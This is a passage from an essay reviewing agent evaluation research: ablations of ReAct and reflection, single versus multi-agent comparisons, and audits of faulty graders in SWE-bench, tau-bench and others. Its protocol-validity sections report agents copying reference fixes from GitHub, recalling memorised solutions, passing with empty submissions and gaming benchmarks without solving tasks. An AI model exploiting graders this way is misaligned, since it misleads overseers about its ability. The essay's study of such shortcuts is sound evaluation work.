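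Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown reflection or debugging to be the source of the gains. They allowed that these methods might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. Their experiment could not have shown the methods to be useless, because GPT-4 solved nine in ten problems on the first try, which left little room for improvement. They also ran no retry loop with GPT-3.5 alone, so when LDB raised that model's accuracy from 73.9% to 80.2%, the gain could have come from the debugging or from the extra tries.

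HumanEval and these models are now dated, but researchers have since applied the same method to newer models and harder tasks, mostly to test multi-agent systems. Many of the reported gains have again shrunk or vanished.

### What the written thoughts contribute

An ablation tests one part of a design, whereas a baseline with equal resources tests the whole. Most agents inherited ReAct's practice of writing thoughts between actions. Yao and colleagues tested this practice on AlfWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores. Using Google's PaLM model, they reported a best success rate of 71% with thoughts and 45% without them.

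Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, asked what the thoughts were doing. AlfWorld has six kinds of task, such as putting an object somewhere, or heating it first. A ReAct prompt contains two worked examples of the same kind as the task ahead, with thoughts that announce each next step. The group changed only these examples:

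- They gathered all the thoughts at the start, as a plan.
- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, which told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They gave hindsight instead of guidance, by showing actions that failed.
- They took both examples from a different kind of task.

The published version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added a baseline whose examples had no thoughts at all. These are the success rates in AlfWorld:

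| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 (June 2023) | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | 34% | 44% | 70% | 43% |
| Standard ReAct | 28% | 51% | 27% | 57% |
| All thoughts at the start | 47% | 62% | 40% | 50% |
| Placebo thoughts | 30% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Failed actions | 43% | 47% | 60% | 53% |
| Both from another kind of task | 2% | 5% | 3% | 7% |

These results refute the general claim that ReAct agents succeed because they interleave thoughts with actions. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts, and all three OpenAI models did better with the thoughts placed together at the start.

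These results don't show that reasoning is useless. For both GPT-3.5 models, the best prompt contained much the same advice as ReAct's but in a different place. Claude Opus's success rate fell from 57% to 30% with the placebo, so the content of the thoughts apparently affected its performance. The GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 tasks each, so the margin of error is about 13 points either way, and many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. A second test, on an online shopping simulation called WebShop, was largely inconclusive because almost every success rate was below 9%.

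The drop in the last row is more consistent. Bhambri and colleagues take it as evidence that the models imitate the nearest example instead of reasoning. The examples also teach the rules of the game, such as the command for heating food, which a model is unlikely to guess. But missing commands can't explain why GPT-3.5-Instruct fell from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to place one object and it had to place two, since that task needs no new commands. With six examples, one of each kind of task, the models that could fit them in had success rates close to those of standard ReAct. A designer therefore doesn't need to know which task is coming, as long as there is an example of every kind.

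None of these models had been trained to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and most leading models since have been. Models with that training don't copy the habit from examples in a prompt, so the ablation can't be repeated on them. A closer equivalent is to vary how much they may think. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) did this with four such models, on questions that require several facts in sequence. Raising the limit on thinking from 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too few for useful reasoning, to 500 increased average accuracy from 29% to 39%. Written reasoning does help these models, but the gain comes more from their training and token limit than from a prompt format.

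### One agent or several

The budget problem is most severe for multi-agent systems, because the design itself multiplies the number of calls to the model. In one kind of debate, five agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. If the question and each answer are about equally long, a formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, implies that this debate uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers. A fair comparison would be with one model that answers 20 times and takes a vote.

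A vote among agents can be more accurate than a debate between them. In 2025, Choi and colleagues ran five-agent debates on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, one run of a single model was right 67.0% of the time and the debates were right 71.5% of the time, an apparent gain of 4.5 points. But a simple vote among the five agents' opening answers, taken before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The discussion used more compute and made the result worse.

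Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons, the multi-agent system beat a single run by one model, but in 53 of these the lead disappeared once the model could answer several times and vote. Under the audit's rule for unequal budgets, a baseline that does at least as well as the team on the same budget or less rules out a gain from teamwork over the best single-agent alternative at that budget. To establish a gain over a particular baseline, the team must beat it when the baseline's budget is at least as large as the team's. The 70 leads that remained after voting are therefore not all evidence for teamwork, since some of the votes used smaller budgets than the teams did.

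Why would discussion make answers worse? In a simple model from the same paper, each round of discussion corrects a fraction *a* of the agents who were wrong and misleads a fraction *b* of those who were right. Average accuracy then moves towards

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, $p^*$ is 75%. Agents that start at 60% improve, and agents that start at 90% get worse. The model assumes that *a* and *b* don't depend on how many of the other agents are right, which is surely too simple, but it shows how the same discussion can help weak agents and harm strong ones.

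Tran and Kiela have a more general argument for the single agent. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. The agents write *M* from *C*, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the original does:

$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M).$$

A team of agents that filters the material first may do better than a single agent that reads all of it, because language models overlook details in long or cluttered contexts. If the single agent took in everything, an agent given only a summary of the same material couldn't know more about the task.

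In Tran and Kiela's experiments, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best at every thinking budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. At that budget, neither approach reasoned usefully, and debate led by 37% to 29% on average. At 500 tokens, the single agent led by 39% to 38%. Some teams still looked stronger on Google's Gemini models, but Tran and Kiela suspect that this was because the teams did more thinking under the same nominal budget. A single call to Gemini 2.5 tended to stop thinking well short of its limit, while a team made several calls.

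The inequality also doesn't cover teams whose members start with different information, such as two analysts who have each read half the files. Splitting the evidence gives agents an opportunity to communicate, but they may not use it. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debating agents separate parts of the evidence for four-choice questions, the agents scored below chance.

### Which tasks suit a team

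Most of these tests used questions with short answers. Agents that work through long tasks with tools might gain more from dividing the labour. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this on six benchmarks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and a program joins their outputs. In a centralized team, one agent directs the others. In a decentralized team, the agents debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines a director with some direct exchange between agents. The study covered 260 configurations, using nine models from three companies. All designs had the same tools and prompts, and a single agent was given as many steps as a whole team.

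| Benchmark and type of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (company analysis) | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% | 17% |

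The transcripts suggest why the extremes differ. In a merger analysis, one agent can read the news while another reads the regulatory filings and a third looks at operations, and a director can combine their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up a recipe, moves the ingredients and crafts the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and used its budget on messages about three simple steps.

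Even in finance, most of the large gain apparently came from searching in parallel, not from coordination. The worst team on that benchmark was the independent one, whose members never communicated, yet it raised the score from 35% to 55%. Having a central agent direct the team added only another 8 points. Some of the gain may also have come from extra computation, since Kim and colleagues recorded overheads of 58% to 515% for the teams despite the equal limits on steps.

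They drew a rule of thumb from these results, that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule predicted the direction of the best team's result in 15 of 16 further comparisons, though each used only 20 tasks. The rule is weaker as an explanation. A statistical model using only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36.0% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, and adding detailed measures of coordination raised that to 37.3%.

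In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) applied the rule to customer service. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They compared the benchmark's ordinary single agent with a team of three built from the same model: a planner that talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. They limited how much the three could write in total. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and type of business, and tied in the other.

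In the two combinations where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, it tied at best and used 5.5 times as many tokens. This is strong evidence against that particular team, but the team had a serious handicap. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three-quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had promised to fix such a fault and repeat the experiment, but they built the fix and did not run the full experiment with it. In the tied combination, the team led by 10 points when a different model played the customer.

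*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that assemble their own teams of agents, and compared them with a vote among five answers from one model. The vote usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. Many of the generated teams had overlapping roles or amounted to little more than a vote themselves. The teams' clearest gains came on very hard mathematics questions, and only with the strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This can fit Kim and colleagues' rule that teams help weak agents, because even a strong model can have a low success rate on a hard enough test.

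The same group also wrote 588 stock-trading puzzles that suit a division of labour. The solver must find each investor's trades in long price tables, work out the profits and compare the investors. A team designed by hand beat the automatically designed ones and, with every model shown except GPT-4o, offered a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than the vote. Ordinary Python code assigned the tasks and picked the final winner, so by Anthropic's definition this was closer to a workflow than to a group of agents. Its designers had also written the puzzles, so they knew exactly how the puzzles worked.

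Companies report larger successes. In June 2025, Anthropic announced that a research system in which Claude Opus 4 led several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had outscored Opus 4 alone by 90% on its internal tests. Anthropic's engineers also reported that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that on one web-research benchmark the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. They regard this as a point in favour of the design, because a single agent eventually fills its context and a team is a practical way to use more tokens on a problem that warrants them. That is a good reason to build a team, but it differs from the claim that agents reason better together.

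Studies of failure can't show on their own whether an agent design causes the gains credited to it. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined transcripts from more than 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. They attributed about 42% of failures to poor specifications or system design, 37% to poor coordination (the figure La Malfa and colleagues cite), and 21% to poor checking. The list can help someone repair a system, but a single agent can also misread a specification or skip a check. Without running one on the same tasks, nobody can tell how many of the failures came from using several agents.

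### How little scaffold is enough

If elaborate designs add little, a very simple agent should do nearly as well. The best-known test of this comes from software repair. In 2024, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton built SWE-agent, which gave the model special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, GPT-4 resolved 18% of the issues with these commands and 11% with only the ordinary command line. The model was the same, so the interface caused the difference.

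A year later the same research group released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. It uses the ordinary command line, with no special commands. With Claude Sonnet 4 it resolved 65% of SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic reported 72.7% for the same model in its own set-up, which was also simple. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent resolved 74%, while Google reported 76.2%.

So a bare loop now achieves most of the score that a more elaborate scaffold does on this benchmark, and better models account for most of the rise since 2024. But scaffolds may still matter. The 8-point gap for Claude Sonnet 4 is large enough to change leaderboard rankings, although the companies' runs may have differed in more than the scaffold. SWE-bench Verified is contaminated, and a model that has memorized a fix needs less help from a scaffold. The tasks are also short, and a two-line fix reveals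 little about how well a scaffold manages memory over several days of work.

Current models may also be able to do some of what SWE-agent's designers built into the scaffold, just as they can now split up problems without a special scheme. If so, those features were a real improvement in 2024 but are redundant now, and an ablation on a current model would not show what they contributed then.

### What exactly is being compared?

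Some of these disputes persist because people use one phrase for different comparisons. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, imagine two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, with the same tools, grader and budget, the four-point difference is evidence about the models, at least within that scaffold. If each ran in an agent tuned by its own developers, the scores compare two complete systems, and nobody can tell from them how much of the difference is due to the model.

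They ask evaluators to state a *candidate boundary* and a *condition policy* before publishing a score. The boundary specifies which parts are being tested, and the policy specifies whether everything else stays fixed or varies according to a plan. If the candidate is a model, its prompt and memory are test conditions and must match those of its rivals, whereas the developers of a complete agent may change both freely under common rules about tasks, grading and resources. Evaluators can also test the robustness of either kind of candidate by deliberately varying the conditions, for example by replacing a fixed set of documents with the live web, and reporting how much the score changes.

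Zhu and colleagues want separate rankings for models and for complete agents, because an agent's score depends on more than its model. Similarly, in motor racing, bench tests of engines and lap times are both valid measurements, but a faster lap doesn't prove that the engine is better, since lap times also depend on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy. Zhu and colleagues accept that the shared scaffold in a model ranking is never neutral, since it may suit one company's models better than another's.

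Neither ranking directly shows whether a design caused a gain. To find out, researchers have to vary the design while keeping the model and the budget fixed. They should preferably do this with several models, because the ReAct ablations and the customer-service experiment both gave different results for different models. Running every model in every scaffold is the most informative plan, but five models and four scaffolds require 20 sets of runs, before any repeats.

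Many practitioners reply that they don't need to know whether an agent's design caused its gains. A company choosing an agent to answer its customers will use the model, prompts, tools and recovery code together, so it should test the complete system. Zhu and colleagues agree that complete systems are the right thing to compare when deciding what to deploy. Kapoor and colleagues likewise separate evaluating models scientifically from what they call a procurement decision, and argue that a buyer should look at the actual price in dollars. A researcher may prefer to compare computing effort because it doesn't change with a supplier's discounts.

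Buyers can therefore leave the question of what causes an agent's gains to researchers, as long as they include a simple alternative in their comparison. A company that compared only the three published agents on HumanEval in April 2024 would have chosen LDB and paid two and a half times as much as it would have for a loop that asked GPT-4 to try again.

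## Do agent benchmarks grade the work correctly?

Even a fair comparison between agents is unreliable if the grader marks their work incorrectly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set out two conditions for trusting a score. The first, *task validity*, is that an agent can solve a task if and only if the agent has the skill that the designers want to measure. The second, *outcome validity*, is that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

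Failures of either condition can make an agent's score too high or too low. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets an unskilled agent succeed or a broken tool makes a skilled one fail. Outcome validity fails when the grader accepts bad work or rejects good work.

Some of the simulated airline customers in τ-bench ask for changes that the rules forbid, such as altering a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the database has not changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes. The grader checks the database correctly, but task validity fails because the agent can pass without applying the rules. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that returned only empty replies would outscore an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

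Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, adding a third part on how developers report results. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. For some faults they also measured the effect on scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Doing nothing counts as success on forbidden requests | Up to 38 points too high |
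| WebArena | The grader overlooks irrelevant text in some answers and accepts empty ones | 1.4 to 5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input's numbers but not its shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can reach the test files | Up to 100% with nothing solved |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | 13 of 46 tasks broke when live websites changed | 28 points too low |

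The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are scores that a useless agent could get, so they don't measure the error in any published score. The figures for KernelBench and OSWorld come from regrading the work of real systems.

### SWE-bench Verified

The most thorough audits concern software repair. To assemble SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

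They found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One narrow test comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted its class diagrams to show each variable's type. The programmer who originally made this change put part of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name isn't in the bug report, so an agent can write equivalent code, call the function something else, and fail at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

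A pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems in a function that solves equations of the form $x^n = a \pmod p$. The benchmark task based on it describes only one of them, a missing solution at $x = 0$, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because o3, a strong model, did not solve them consistently, though people often quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI's audit left out 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those tasks evidently accept some good solutions, but they may also accept bad ones. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) covered the full benchmark by having two language models read every task and its tests. Both models judged the tests too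 strict in 117 tasks, or 23%.

Narrow tests also reward models for remembering a project's code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, its tests and the original fix, and allowed it 15 turns to vary its approach. Another model labelled how much each answer revealed, and a further check made sure GPT-5 had not given the solution away. Given a fragment of one bug report, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the programmer had added. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change in an astronomy library and quoted the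 comment beside it word for word.

All three models had therefore seen at least some of the tasks or their solutions in training, but the probe doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, reasoned that if the leading agents solved the same tasks because they remembered them, older tasks should be easier. They found no detectable relation between a task's age and how often the ten best agents solved it. This is only weak evidence against contamination, because every task in the benchmark was public before those agents' models came out.

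### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor after its probe found less contamination there and no model could recite a complete fix. An audit of the benchmark's public part, which has 731 tasks in several programming languages, led OpenAI to withdraw the recommendation in July.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The estimate of about 30% summarizes these two counts. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults there went uncounted.

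Besides overly strict tests, the reviewers found tests that checked too little and instructions that omitted requirements or contradicted the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The top score at the time was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed all the others. A test that checks too little will accept an incomplete solution, and an agent can also guess a missing detail, remember it, or look it up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of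 those tasks.

Other audits of the same 731 tasks give very different totals. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, dropped tasks from its evaluation based on an independent public audit. Dan and colleagues, from Reflection AI and the benchmark's developer, Scale AI, revised the whole benchmark.

| Audit | How it worked | Tasks faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Public audit used in *One to More, More to One* | Mostly mechanical evidence of a fault | 112 (15%) |
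| OpenAI, first route | AI agents, then a researcher | 200 (27%) |
| OpenAI, second route | Five engineers per task | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Two language models, strict tests only | 258 (35%) |
| Dan and colleagues | AI audits and engineers; counts every task repaired or removed | 480 (66%) |

Much of the disagreement comes from the audits counting different faults. Over half of the 480 tasks had faults in the software that runs the tests or in the computer set-up, and another 21 were "miscellaneous", which includes instructions reworded without any defect. That leaves 212 tasks, or 29%, with faults in the instructions or the tests themselves. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the categories don't match exactly.

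The revised benchmark has 642 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them. In one repaired task, the agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The old instructions said to preserve names exactly, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the tests required "Sample". No configuration had solved the task before the repair, but all five systems that Dan and colleagues tried succeeded once the instructions mentioned removing the ".app" ending.

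In such a case, the earlier failures are weak evidence about the agents' skill. The 99.4% is harder to interpret, because the revision removed 89 tasks and added details that agents previously had to work out themselves. The original fixes were also public before the models were released, so the models may have learned them in training, which cutting off network access can't undo.

### Correct fixes that fail and wrong fixes that pass

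Graders make errors in both directions, and the effect depends on how good the agent is. Let *a* be the share of tasks that the agent really solves, *r* the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and *q* the share of faulty work that it accepts. The agent's score is then

$$m = a(1-r) + (1-a)q.$$

Suppose that *r* and *q* are both 10%. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks scores 26%, one that solves half scores 50%, and one that solves 90% scores 82%. The same grader therefore overstates the performance of weak agents and understates that of strong ones. Overly strict tests can hardly have affected Claude 2's score in 2023, when it resolved about 2% of SWE-bench, but they may cause most of the failures of an agent that solves nearly everything.

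Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure how much correct work the tests reject. They count a test as too strict if it would reject a reasonable, correct fix by a competent developer who knows the project and has read the issue, but has seen neither the tests nor the original solution. For example, a Django date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue asked for the crash to stop, but the tests required the field to return exactly "0-0-0".

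The 30 highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. That gap could mean that the tests were unfair, or simply that the tasks were hard. So Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen these tests where they required something the issue didn't specify, and checked that the unrepaired code still failed and the original fix still passed. 61% of the patches passed the loosened tests.

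A looser test will also let some wrong patches through. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a sample of the patches, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. They therefore treat as an upper limit their estimate that, because of strict tests, each of the 30 submissions lost credit for between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points.

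In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite error on the same benchmark, wrong patches that pass the tests. They wrote tests for lines of code that the original tests never ran. Then they had a language model invent plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch the ones that still passed. Of 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,184, about one in five. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the top agent's fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

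One of these Django tasks involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five patches worked for ordinary passwords but failed when the password was stored as a number. The original programmer had handled that case, but the original test didn't check it. A developer could still object that the issue was about something else, which would make the new test too strict. Yu and colleagues included steps to loosen new tests that were tied too closely to the original fix, but language models made those judgements too.

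Taken at face value, the two studies imply that a typical leading agent loses up to 9 points because the tests reject correct patches and gains almost 15 because they accept wrong ones. The true figures are uncertain because each method tends to overstate the error it was built to find. Loosening a test can let a wrong patch pass, and adding a test can cause a correct one to fail. Even perfect tests would show only that the code works, not that a project's maintainers would want it.

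### When the answer key is wrong

A faulty grader also distorts other measurements of an agent. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, which they compared with results on all 50. Without the faulty tasks, the agents were more accurate and seemed better at judging their own work.

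After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent that reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 90 right is well calibrated. But if the answer key is wrong for 20 of those tasks, and the agent answered 18 of them correctly, the grader marks those 18 correct answers as failures. The agent's recorded accuracy is then 72%, so it looks overconfident by 18 points.

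The same reasoning may explain why consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result on every run, did not reliably improve on the clean tasks. An agent that gives the same correct answer five times will fail five times against a wrong answer key, which counts as perfectly consistent. However, if the 24 faulty tasks were also harder than the rest, removing them would have raised accuracy and improved calibration even if their answer keys had been correct.

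### Language models as judges

When no test or database can show whether an agent succeeded, developers often use another language model as a judge. WebArena does this for some answers. Some of its questions have no answer, so the correct reply is "N/A", but Zhu and colleagues found that the judge also accepted an empty reply. WebArena's developers had not measured the judge's accuracy or consistency before relying on it.

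More recent work has measured the accuracy of judges, mostly those that look for faults in benchmarks or signs of cheating. Aggarwal and Hu tested theirs on 94 tasks that human annotators had cleared and nearly every leading agent had solved, so any flag counted as false. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 17 of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4. GPT-6.1 Sol had also flagged all 4 of Claude's, so requiring agreement from a second company's judge removed none of Claude's false flags. Those 4 may not all have been mistakes, because in each case the tests did enforce a choice that the issue left open, and agents happened to make the expected one.

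These were also clear cases, and Aggarwal and Hu did not measure accuracy on borderline ones. They cite a 2026 study by Jongwon Park, which tested AI auditors on faults that benchmark maintainers had acknowledged. Crediting an auditor whenever it flagged a faulty task overstated its detection rate by up to 54 percentage points, evidently because an auditor can flag the right task for the wrong reason.

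Engineers often overrule AI auditors. In the SWE-bench Pro revision, two AI-based audits flagged 200 tasks, and engineers rejected the flags on 45. The least reliable flags were those for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution. But in OpenAI's audit, engineers found more faults than the agents did. The engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

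Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Engineers approved all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but two years later other engineers judged dozens of them flawed. Still, a human panel at least reports how often its members disagree. A benchmark that relies on a model judge without checking it against people gives no estimate of *r* or *q*, so nobody can tell how far off its scores are.

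### Protocol validity

Even when a grader marks an answer correctly, the score can mislead because of how the agent got the answer. Shao, Chen and colleagues introduced the term *protocol validity* for this problem in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (July 2026). A benchmark's protocol includes everything between the task and the score: the environment, the information the agent can reach, the scoring rule, and any check on how the agent earned its credit. The protocol is valid if an agent needs the intended skill to succeed. Protocol validity resembles task validity but applies to the whole procedure rather than to single tasks.

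One task in the AutoLab benchmark is to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known design uses 60 comparisons and is available online. An agent submitted that design and received full marks, but the record of its run shows no attempt to discover one. Although the answer is correct and looking it up broke no rule, the result isn't evidence that the agent can invent sorting networks.

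Shao and colleagues call a score misleading only if it meets three conditions. The protocol must *expose* a shortcut, the agent must *exploit* it, and the result must *mislead* by earning credit that people will take as evidence of skill. If an agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it, they don't count the score as misleading. A score can also mislead when the agent does nothing. In WildClawBench, the grader gave full credit for an empty submission.

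They measure the damage as the difference between the score obtained with the shortcut and the score on the same task without it:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

Frontier Science poses research problems drawn from published papers. Agents with web access often found the source paper and copied its reasoning. Answers that closely matched the source averaged 0.85 out of 1, and the others averaged 0.40, a gap of about 0.45. In the five cases where a comparison was possible, the gap ranged from 0.45 to 1. These were known failures, so they show how large the distortion can get but not its typical size.

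Estimating how often this happens is harder. The group used a language model to examine 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. It found misleading scores in 67% of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. On every other benchmark the rate was below 22%, and on five it was zero. Five of the samples, including the one from SWE-bench Verified, contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates can't be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. The model also misjudged some runs. In a set of 50 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled as copied or genuine, it flagged 29 of the 38 copied runs and 2 of the 12 genuine ones.

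Whether a shortcut is legitimate depends on what the benchmark's developers say they are measuring. An engineer who needs a sorting network should look one up, and an employer would want an agent to do the same. The AutoLab result would be a fair success on a test of getting work done and is misleading only as evidence of discovery. Software repair has the same ambiguity, but downloading the official fix for a bug shows little about how an agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed. When Pujun Zheng and colleagues blocked such leaks in SWE-bench Pro in 2026, 186 of one model's successes became failures, while only 15 failures became successes.

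In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. This proves exposure, in Shao and colleagues' terms, but not that the agents on public leaderboards earned their places this way.

### Do the rankings survive?

People who defend flawed benchmarks often say that the ranking of agents matters more than their exact scores. The formula for *m* partly supports this. If a grader has the same error rates for every agent, the better agent still scores higher, provided that *r* and *q* add up to less than 1. The gaps between scores do shrink, so with *r* and *q* both at 10%, a true difference of 70 points shows up as 56. Errors of this size couldn't have produced the rise on SWE-bench Verified from low scores to nearly 80%.

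On SWE-bench Verified, the grading errors favoured some agents over others, so correcting them changed the rankings. Under Yu and colleagues' stronger tests, the first-placed agent lost 16.6 points and dropped to fifth, while the second-placed agent lost 12 and took the lead. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, 28 of the top 30 submissions changed rank, some by as many as ten places. Liu and colleagues cite another audit in which removing faulty tasks changed the order and raised average scores by 9.9%.

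But counts of changed ranks exaggerate the problem, because the original ranks often separated agents with nearly equal scores. Liu and colleagues compared neighbours on the leaderboard using only the tasks that one agent had solved and the other had not. Typically there were about 61 such tasks, and the scores differed by one, for example 31 to 30. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top 30 differed by more than chance could explain, so almost any regrading will reshuffle the list. Agents further apart are easier to distinguish. Of all 435 possible pairs in the top 30, 194 differed significantly when tested one at a time, and 41 still did after a correction for multiple comparisons.

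Faulty grading is a separate problem from statistical noise, but it makes the noise worse at the top of a leaderboard. Once the leaders have solved nearly every fair task, most of the remaining tasks either don't separate them or separate them for poor reasons. Liu and colleagues doubt that faults explain why some tasks go unsolved. Engineers had estimated in advance that a third of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten solved would take a person over an hour, while half of those that all ten solved would take under 15 minutes, which suggests that the unsolved tasks are simply harder. Yet Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 had solved, and flagged tasks had much lower success rates at every level of difficulty. Difficulty and unfairness may go together, since a longer fix involves more choices that a test can wrongly enforce.

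Better grading has also not restored a clear ranking of the top models. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%, a difference of about two tasks in 642. Dan and colleagues accept that such gaps do not reflect a difference in ability. Weaker systems are still distinguishable, with scores as low as 87.2%. On 51 tasks that Dan and colleagues selected as especially hard, scores range from 52.9% to 98%. They chose those tasks partly because several model families had failed them, so the selection explains part of the wide range.

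## What does an average success rate leave out?

Suppose two agents each average 80% on the same ten tasks. Agent A always solves the same eight and fails the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt.

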